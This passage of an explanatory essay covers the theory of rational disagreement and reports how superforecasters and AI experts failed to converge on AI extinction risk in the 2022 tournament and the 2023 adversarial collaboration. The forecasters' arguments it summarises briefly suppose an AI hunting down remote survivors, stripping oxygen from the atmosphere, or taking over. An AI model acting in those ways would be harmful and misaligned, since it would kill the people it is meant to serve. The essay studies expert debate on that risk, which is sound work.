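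*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which people who agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know. Roughly, each person's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The dice example fails this condition because neither roll helps alone, but the two together settle the answer. A risk that requires two things, such as a workable pathogen and a group willing to release it, also fails it. A specialist in pathogens and a specialist in such groups could agree on a probability with no guarantee that it reflected their combined knowledge.

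Rational forecasters can also disagree for several rounds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite record of alternating estimates could come from two rational people with a common prior. In one of their constructions, the first person says 3/4 every time, while the second says 1/4 twice and then switches to 3/4. Disagreement over a few rounds of a tournament therefore can't prove on its own that somebody reasoned badly. But the constructions rely on information arranged to produce the chosen record, and it would be a strange coincidence if dozens of forecasters were all a round or two away from sudden agreement.

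The one exception is that if one rational person announces a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. Some participants in the 2022 tournament entered zero for extinction risks while others gave positive answers, so at least one premise did not hold for them, perhaps only because those who entered zero had rounded.

### How long the conversation must be

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), expected to find that honest people might need an absurdly long conversation to agree. He found instead that two people with a common prior can get within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

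1 / (δε²).

Each message needs only two bits, enough to pick one of four options, and the limit doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

This guarantee is less reassuring for very small probabilities, because ε is the absolute difference between two probabilities. With δ at 10%, getting within 10 percentage points takes on the order of a thousand messages, and getting within 0.1 points takes on the order of ten million. The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% started less than three points apart, so only the tighter kind of guarantee would be useful to them. The formula gives an upper limit, and real conversations could be much shorter.

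Computation is a greater obstacle to agreement than communication. Aaronson also devised a procedure for people with limited computing power, but the work it requires grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he conceded that it wasn't practical.

He also pointed out that ideal forecasters, unlike human ones, can't predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%, then once she has told him, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. He might say 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't be able to predict which, because her estimate already accounts for everything she knows, including what Bob has said. By the same reasoning, an AI expert who has announced 3% should have no idea whether a superforecaster's next answer will be higher or lower than that. Probably few participants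 in the 2022 tournament saw each other's forecasts this way.

### What forecasters must know about each other

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four less obvious assumptions that Aumann's proof also requires. It must be common knowledge which prior the people share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that each updates only on truths, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Lederman weakened these assumptions one at a time and found cases in which two people openly disagree even though they share a prior and update correctly.

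Unfounded suspicion could therefore be enough to keep forecasters from agreeing. If a superforecaster thinks that AI experts may have talked themselves into overestimating the risk over the years, she will treat their 3% estimate as weak evidence, even if they reasoned perfectly. Aumann made a similar point in 1976, writing that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic biases, such as a tendency to disregard unpleasant information.

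Honesty raises the same difficulty, since a listener has to believe that the speaker is honest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, noted that it can be hard to make honest estimates common knowledge for the same reasons that it is hard to share data, such as the danger of spreading some information. A biosecurity specialist who can't explain why a pathogen worries her could in theory convey her concern through a number alone, but only to people who trust her enough to infer that she has reasons she can't share. Bostrom and colleagues added that disagreements often survive even after everyone has received the relevant facts and discussed them.

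### Must rational people share a prior?

Economists call the first premise the common prior assumption. John Harsanyi defended it in the 1960s, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for giving different probabilities. Aumann wrote that the assumption matters for Delphi panels because reconciling people's estimates makes sense if they are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they have "innate" differences in their priors.

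In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, the economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why his profession accepted that people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. He also used Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors. If people shared priors, they could never disagree in public, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman replied that this argument needs the four extra assumptions, so public disagreement among scientists or jurors doesn't prove that their priors differ. He defends the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational degree of confidence.

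In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that people should take the theorem seriously as a criticism of their own behaviour. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), they wrote that another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, and that this summary is powerful enough to remove any disagreement due to different information. They concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, because people favour their own reasoning in a way they would criticise in others.

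Aaronson summarised a challenge to anyone who blames disagreement on differing priors. Having different friends or teachers is a difference in experience, so two people who differ only in this way started with the same prior. Once all experience is set aside, only genes could make people's priors differ, and it is hard to keep trusting an opinion if you know you would hold the opposite one with different genes.

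Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned this challenge into a formal result. Two astronomers, for example, might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and blame their priors. Hanson supposed that each also has beliefs about how people come to have their priors. To keep his own prior consistently with those beliefs, an astronomer must think that this prior would have favoured a finite universe only in circumstances where a finite universe was more likely, and that his colleague's prior doesn't track the truth in this way. Ordinary genetics can't justify that, because whether people inherit genes for optimism doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

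A superforecaster who thought her low estimate came from a cheerful temperament would have the same problem. But she could say that organisers selected her for accuracy, and an AI expert could point to years of technical work. Each would then have grounds for trusting their own starting point over the other's. Their underlying disagreement would be about which kind of experience produces good judgement, and evidence could at least partly settle that.

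Aaronson argued against common priors. He doubted that anything could determine what the shared prior should be. One proposal gives more probability to experiences that a short computer program could generate, but the resulting prior depends on the choice of programming language. He also saw a large gap between understanding another person's point of view and adopting it. Still, he rejected the conclusion that every prior is equally rational, because some prior could then justify almost any belief.

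Forecasters can have different priors for ordinary reasons, such as choosing different reference classes. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that anything can happen once people no longer share a prior. For example, when forecasters start with different priors but interpret the evidence in the same way, their disagreement follows a strict pattern.

### When forecasters agree about the evidence

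Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. They then see evidence that both consider ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The first forecaster's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The second's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. The table continues the example with further independent evidence of the same strength.

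| Pieces of evidence | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.52 |
| One | 1.0% | 71.4% | 70.4 | 5.52 |
| Two | 9.1% | 96.2% | 87.1 | 5.52 |
| Three | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 | 5.52 |
| Four | 90.9% | 99.96% | 9.0 | 5.52 |

As with the two parents' flu tests, the gap in percentage points grows at first, even though the forecasters agree completely about what the evidence means. It starts to shrink only with the third piece of evidence. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would have narrowed the gap immediately, lowering the original estimates to 0.01% and 2.4%.

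If differing priors alone explain a disagreement, new evidence should move everyone's log-odds in the same direction by the same amount. In FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median rose while the concerned group's fell, which a single piece of shared evidence could not have caused. Each group might have learned something the other already knew, though both changes were small enough to be noise.

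### Why a long record would help

Four strong pieces of evidence brought the two forecasters to within 9 percentage points. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose two people watch the same endless sequence of observations. If they rule out the same sets of possible sequences, each should be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will eventually become arbitrarily close.

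For example, two commuters want to know how often their train is late. One starts with an estimate of 50%, and is only as confident as if he had seen one late train and one punctual one. The other starts with 1%, and is as confident as if she had seen 100 trains, one of them late. After ten days with three late trains, their estimates are 33% and 3.6%. After a thousand days with 300 late trains, their estimates are 30% and 27%.

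Forecasters who don't meet the condition about ruling out sequences may never agree. If one commuter were certain that each train had exactly a 50% chance of being late, and the other were certain that the chance was 60%, they would never agree, because each would have ruled out the long-run record that the other expects.

The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly opinions merge, which is the main difficulty for catastrophe forecasts. Forecasters can't measure the risk of human extinction from its observed frequency. Even if one forecaster puts the risk at 20% per century and another at 0.1%, humanity would have to survive about 21 centuries for the evidence to favour the lower figure by a factor of 100.

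Forecasters have longer records of less severe events, such as false missile alarms, laboratory accidents and failures of AI systems. They could come to agree on how often these events happen and still disagree about extinction, because nobody has observed how the two are related.

### Reading the same evidence differently

A false missile alarm that a crew catches in time could mean that the warning system is fragile or the people running it are careful. Suppose two forecasters agree on the following chances that such an alarm comes to light in a given year.

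| What caught alarms mainly reflect | If the risk of nuclear war is high | If the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile systems | 60% | 20% |
| Careful crews | 20% | 60% |

The first forecaster sees a 20% chance that the risk is high and is 90% confident that caught alarms reflect fragile systems. The second sees a 1% chance that the risk is high and is 90% confident that caught alarms reflect careful crews. When they learn of a caught alarm, the first forecaster moves from 20% to 37% and the second from 1% to 0.4%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and each is now more convinced of their original view.

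Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, explained when the same evidence can move rational people in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on the claim in dispute, and people agree on how likely that evidence is under each answer, they must all move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, as the alarms depend on the quality of the crews. The paper argued that some classic findings of such polarisation, which psychologists had often treated as proof of bias, were compatible with rational updating.

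More evidence of the same kind won't necessarily make the forecasters agree. Suppose the two watch long enough to know for certain that alarms occur in 60% of years. That record doesn't distinguish between high risk with fragile systems and low risk with careful crews. The first forecaster ends at 69% and the second at 0.1%.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, proved more generally that people who are certain how their signals relate to the truth will usually agree after seeing enough of them. But a very small amount of uncertainty about that relation can leave them far apart even after an unlimited number of signals. Whether they agree depends on how much probability each gives to unlikely interpretations that would fit the signals.

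Strictly speaking, these forecasters also have different priors. Aaronson noted that forecasters with a complete common prior would assign the same probability to each way of weighing the evidence. The distinction is still useful to anyone organising a discussion, because the two forecasters would gain little from another list of near misses but might make progress by studying how crews handle alarms.

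### How far to move when an equal disagrees

Philosophers have asked what an ordinary person should do on learning that a peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question, disagrees. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagined two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, $43 and $45. He argued that each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by citing their own calculation, because the disagreement is a reason to doubt that calculation.

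Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gave another argument for this conciliatory view. If you favoured your own answer every time a peer disagreed, after enough disagreements you would have to conclude that you were the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly defended the steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 1%. One forecaster weighs it correctly and says 1%, while a peer misreads it and says 20%. If both had to adopt a figure in between, the first would abandon a correct estimate because of someone else's mistake, and both would hold an estimate that the evidence doesn't support. In later work Kelly accepted that a peer's opinion is also evidence, but argued that it adds to the original evidence rather than replacing it. Conciliationists object that the forecaster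 who made the mistake feels just as sure of having read the evidence correctly, but Kelly holds that equal confidence doesn't make the two estimates equally reasonable.

The midpoint between two forecasts also depends on the scale. The average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10% in plain probabilities but 1.6% in log-odds. With plain probabilities, it also matters whether the forecasters average before or after they update on new evidence. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the catastrophe, they end at 53% if they average first and 36% if they update first. Averaging in log-odds gives 14% either way.

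Opposing groups of forecasters often doubt that they are peers. Elga noted this problem in disputes over subjects such as abortion, where opponents disagree about so many related questions that neither has much reason to consider the other equally reliable. Under the conciliatory view, each group must then decide how much weight the other deserves without relying on the disputed arguments. Even a small weight can require a large change. If the 0.1% forecaster and the 20% forecaster each gave the other one-tenth of the weight in an arithmetic average, her estimate would rise from 0.1% to 2.1%, while his would fall only from 20% to 18%.

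The groups in FRI's 2023 project seem to have given each other's estimates very little weight. If deference alone had caused their revisions, and they had averaged probabilities, the sceptics would have given the concerned group less than 0.1% of the weight, and the concerned group would have given the sceptics about 20%. If they had averaged log-odds instead, the weights would have been about 3% and 5% respectively. The concerned group may have given the sceptics even less weight than this, since some of its members lowered their estimates because policymakers had started paying attention to AI.

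On the conciliatory view, such low weights need independent support, such as a much better forecasting record. Neither group in the 2022 tournament has such a record, because the two were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, although either could argue that short-run accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100. The steadfast view would allow a group to keep its forecast if it had weighed the evidence correctly. But a group's confidence doesn't show that it has, so it would still have to re-examine the other side's arguments and find where they fail.

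## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament is the largest test of whether forecasters who exchange reasons come to agree about catastrophe. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made thousands of forecasts and wrote millions of words. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues concluded in their peer-reviewed account that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

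### Who saw whose reasons

Philip Tetlock's research team invited people to sign up through an online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The team explained in the form that it would bring together specialists and superforecasters, who would compete on how accurate their forecasts were and how persuasive their reasons were. The tournament had four stages, and its questions covered AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war over periods from less than three years to more than thirty.

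| Stage | Whose forecasts and reasons participants saw | What the stage added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only their own | An independent starting point |
| 2 | Teammates of their own type | Knowledge from people with a similar background |
| 3 | A mixed team of superforecasters and experts | The other group's case |
| 4 | Their mixed team, and the work of other teams | Arguments their own team had missed |

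The two groups first met in stage 3, after participants had spent time with others from their own group. Everyone went through the stages in the same order over several months, so a change in forecasts between two stages could come from meeting new people, but also from the news, more time to think, or other participants leaving.

Each participant also interacted with only a small share of the others, so the two groups as a whole would have converged only if similar arguments had succeeded separately in many teams. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

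### What earned money

The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2030, for accurately predicting other people's forecasts on questions about later years, and for written reasons that persuaded others.

The financial incentives gave participants good reason to explain their views and understand other people's, but much less reason to change their minds. Reciprocal scoring rewarded them for predicting other people's forecasts, not for agreeing with them. An AI expert who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10% could score well by correctly predicting medians of 3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters, without changing her own figure. Persuasion prizes went to the people who wrote the arguments, while readers who changed their estimates for 2100 in response got no direct reward.

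### The final estimates

In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. The experts in the table's AI and nuclear rows are specialists in those subjects.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 | 0.93 |
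| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6.0 | 1.84 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 2.09 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.01 |
| Extinction from natural causes | about 0.004% | about 0.004% | near 0 | about 1 | near 0 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in percentage points, specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, the AI gap was more than five times the nuclear gap in percentage points, but the two were almost equal as ratios and in log-odds. The nuclear gap looks small in percentage points mainly because both groups' estimates were low.

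The groups also disagreed about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question. By this measure, the disagreement explains slightly more of the sixfold gap on extinction than the groups' disagreement about whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

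The superforecasters' own answers varied widely by cause.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1 in 80 |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggested this was because people in bunkers or on remote islands might survive a war or a plague, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt them down. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe from natural pathogens was about 1%.

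The organisers left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about information hazards, in this case that detailed discussion of how to cause a terrible pandemic might help someone do it. Most participants answered these questions only once, in a survey after the tournament, so their answers can't show whether exchange would have narrowed the disagreement.

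Teams did discuss some less sensitive biological questions. Astral Codex Ten calculated from past centuries that the chance of a natural pandemic by 2100 was about 20%. The experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, a difference of only a factor of two. Both groups could reasonably have gone below the historical rate because medicine has improved.

### How far the estimates moved

Modest changes of mind could have narrowed the gap on AI. If the superforecasters had ended at 0.64% and the AI experts at 1.8%, the log-odds gap between them would have been half as large. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The AI experts still disagreed widely among themselves.

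Discussion did bring the groups closer on a more concrete question, the future cost of the most expensive AI training run. The experts' forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and then fell, while the superforecasters' rose a little. One argument for low forecasts was that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. For 2024, the experts' median forecast was $65 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten cited a leaked estimate of $63 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. If costs kept rising like that, discussion made the experts' longer-run forecasts less accurate.

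The organisers also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide resources between risks. Both times, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 more researchers' time, even though their estimates differed by a factor of eight. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters put AI first before the tournament but nuclear war first afterwards, while the experts put AI first both times. The groups therefore moved apart on that ranking, though a small change in the amounts could have reversed the order.

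Later events did not change many minds either. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not. Between summer 2022 and summer 2023, the estimate of an AI catastrophe on the public forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15%. New users may account for some of that rise, but it still weakens the case that nothing had happened to justify a revision.

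### The arguments the teams wrote down

Each team summarised the main reasons its members gave for high and low forecasts. These summaries are the best record of the arguments participants heard.

Team members with low estimates of extinction risk often argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to groups with no outside contact. Another reasoned that an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons.

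Others replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect of something else. For example, it might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill people on remote islands without the AI having to search for them. Neither side had a historical case from which to estimate how likely this was, so they could understand each other's arguments and still weigh them very differently.

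The forecasters disagreed in a similar way about whether people would stay in control of nuclear weapons. Some expected governments to keep a human in charge because an AI's faster decisions would bring little benefit and considerable danger. Others thought armed forces wanted faster responses to a suspected attack and would therefore hand over more of the decision to AI.

Both sides even used some of the same facts. Several forecasters took the growing interest in AI safety as a sign that researchers would solve the problem in time. Another team noted that safety research was progressing more slowly than AI capabilities. It cited a separate forecasting contest in which participants had underestimated progress on most AI tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety.

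The organisers wrote, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduced, that the superforecasters' low estimates did not come mainly from expecting AI progress to stall. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for three AI tests in 2030. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform society as much, arrived by 2070. The median among the 78 superforecasters who answered was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI in the tournament. The median among AI experts was 6%, up from 2%, though only about twenty answered.

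These increases may be misleading because the survey question was about "human extinction" and did not name AI as the cause. The new medians of 1% and 6% equal the two groups' tournament medians for extinction from all causes, so some participants may have given their estimate for all causes combined. If so, the answers are weak evidence of how much the arrival of AGI would have changed their view of AI, though they do show that a large gap between the groups remained when everyone assumed AGI would arrive.

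### What participants said about persuasion

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of his group, wrote an account that Astral Codex Ten quoted at length. He reported that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could see why someone who followed AI through the news would think so, since people had overstated its progress for decades. But he had spent so much time among people who took the technology seriously that he was unprepared to argue the point, and he couldn't get the sceptics to look closely enough to understand his reasons.

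McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey guessed that this person had other, similar doubts that never came up.

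McCluskey blamed part of the difficulty on the number of questions. The tournament had 59, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. An even spread would have put about three members of a twelve-person team on each question, although the main extinction questions probably drew more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

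Laird, another participant, doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. He had often changed his mind in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in written exchanges where people replied at different times. He wanted to arrange calls and set up a chat server, though he recognised that this would have been hard to organise and would have made the exchanges harder to study.

A third participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, said he spent around 90 minutes on one forecast about a pandemic. Feedback often arrived more than a week later, when he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. He found other people's notes hard to read because many had written them in a hurry, and he thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

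Participants disagreed about when the useful discussion happened. McCluskey thought his team had little left to gain after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Another participant said the best discussions came late in the tournament. Teams may have differed, or the less interested people may have left by then.

McCluskey also said he saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know. If others had the same experience, the exchange gave them few new facts to update on. Under Aumann's theorem, they would still have to respond to each other's estimates, but only if they trusted how the others had reached them. Scott Alexander, an outsider who writes Astral Codex Ten, did respond in that way, lowering his own estimate of AI-caused extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the results. He said McCluskey's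 description of the arguments was the strongest reason not to go lower.

### Who took part and who left

The tournament was meant to combine specialist knowledge with forecasting skill, but some participants thought it had too little of either. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. Astral Codex Ten raised the possibility that some of the AI experts worked on subjects such as robot arms and had never encountered the arguments about extinction. If so, the superforecasters who resisted those arguments may not have heard them from the people best able to make them.

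One participant whom the organisers counted as a superforecaster said he wasn't really one, and estimated that only a third of his group had joined the discussion. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. He hoped the organisers had removed such answers.

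Low effort can't easily explain the whole result, because the institute found little change even among the most active participants. But if two-thirds of a team stayed silent, an active member might still have heard few serious objections.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement treats preventing extinction as an important cause. The organisers acknowledged in their 2023 report that the experts who signed up were not representative of their fields. The medians therefore describe two groups of volunteers, and a broader sample of AI researchers might have started closer to the superforecasters or further from them.

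Dropout made this problem worse. Readers who discussed the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A group's median can change when people leave, even if nobody revises a forecast. If five experts started at 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 6% and 12%, their median would rise from 3% to 6% if the two lowest left. If the two highest left instead, it would fall to 1%, which would look like convergence with the superforecasters. Comparing the first and last forecasts of only those who stayed avoids this error, but it doesn't show how those who left would have responded to the later stages.

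One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were probably more open to unusual ideas, and so more likely to accept that the risks were large. He proposed checking this by giving participants personality tests and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison, but his explanation remains untested. A participant who replied agreed that dropout had contributed to the lack of convergence, but thought other causes mattered more and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

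### Forecasts that nobody could score

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used participants' skill at predicting each other's forecasts as another sign of who was likely to be right. Participants who were better at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The best fifth of the superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of the AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3%, not far above the superforecasters' 2.13%.

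The scoring can make it look as if experts who understood the superforecasters came to agree with them, even if no one was persuaded. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert who already held a low estimate would have found it easier to guess the superforecasters' low median. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting each other, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The organisers pointed out that superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

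They also cited evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, but cautioned that this might not hold for the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

The material organisers gave participants may also have influenced their estimates before any exchange began. For AI risk, it listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%. One participant, who put AI-caused extinction at 22%, suspected that colleagues had treated the highest published estimates, around 10%, as the highest a reasonable person could give. Other participants copied the structure of a published calculation and put in their own numbers. If the list moved everyone towards the same few figures, some convergence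 had happened before stage 1, and the first forecasts were less independent than they appeared.

### The authors' explanation

In the 2023 report, the organisers called the lack of convergence their most puzzling result. In the peer-reviewed version, Karger and colleagues argued that it would be puzzling among ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so among people of limited rationality who looked for evidence to confirm their views. Such people would do this more freely on long-run questions, because no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reported that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

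These findings fit the explanation, but they also fit others. An unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only once it exceeds human ability would give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later decades. People may overestimate others' concern because they spend time mostly with people who share it. The superforecasters also lacked feedback, so they could keep a very low estimate for 2100 with as little fear of embarrassment as the worried participants had. The explanation may therefore be right about why both groups held their positions, but it gives no strong reason to think that the worried participants were the ones who were wrong.

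The published paper also left some of the statistical questions open. The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, had experts evaluate the 2023 report. It later used the AI model Claude 4.5 to compare that report with the journal version. According to that comparison, some changes might have followed from the reviewers' comments, but the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including further statistical measures and tests. The Unjournal invited the authors to respond and acknowledged that the suggested changes might not have been justified.

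Many of the participants' complaints could be addressed with fewer questions, smaller groups, live conversation and people who already knew the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute tried much of this in 2023, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe still differed by roughly 20 percentage points.

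## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 partly to test whether the tournament had failed to produce agreement because the two sides hadn't engaged enough with each other. Under the hypothesis that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the groups should agree more once they had engaged enough to understand each other's arguments. By the end, each group could describe the other's case fairly well, but most of the disagreement remained.

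### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. All 11 sceptics had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, they first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, for names, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

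Unlike the tournament, this study focused on one question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of its other questions were meant to help explain the disagreement about that one. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics prepared more than the concerned participants. The organisers asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be unusually important, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The study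 was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds after hearing the case for concern at length than of whether concerned people would change theirs.

Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and occasionally stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, roughly three per participant. There were 121 possible pairs of opponents, so at most 29% of them spoke in a moderated call.

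### Whose forecasts moved, and why

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. These changes don't suggest that the sceptics as a group became more worried. The ratio between the two groups' means hardly changed, from 53 to 52, unlike the ratio between their medians.

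In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, all of them would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so something probably made this group less worried.

Three of the six lowered their forecasts because of the political reaction to AI after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation. These changes add up to 38 percentage points, about three-quarters of the group's total drop. If the sceptics' arguments had caused the rest of the drop, they would have lowered the group's mean by only a little over one point.

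Of the other three, one cited learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the closest any of the six came to being persuaded by evidence about the risk itself. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and the third gave no reason.

Other people seem to have become more worried over the same period, judging by the rise in the Metaculus estimate. People who already expected AI to become dangerous may have been less surprised by GPT-4 than by the response to it.

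These revisions also raise a doubt about asking people what would change their minds. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about particular AI policies, concerned participants often expected that adopting the policies would make little difference to their estimates. Yet a few of them revised their estimates substantially during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so the remaining disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive in remote places, a common argument in the tournament.

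### Could each side state the other's case?

In a survey at the end of the project, the organisers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each group's account of its opponents' arguments with the opponents' own account.

The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern rests on theory with few real examples. They also thought people would probably learn to control AI and that 2100 was too soon for the worst dangers. The concerned group's summary included most of these arguments, although the timing objection was less prominent.

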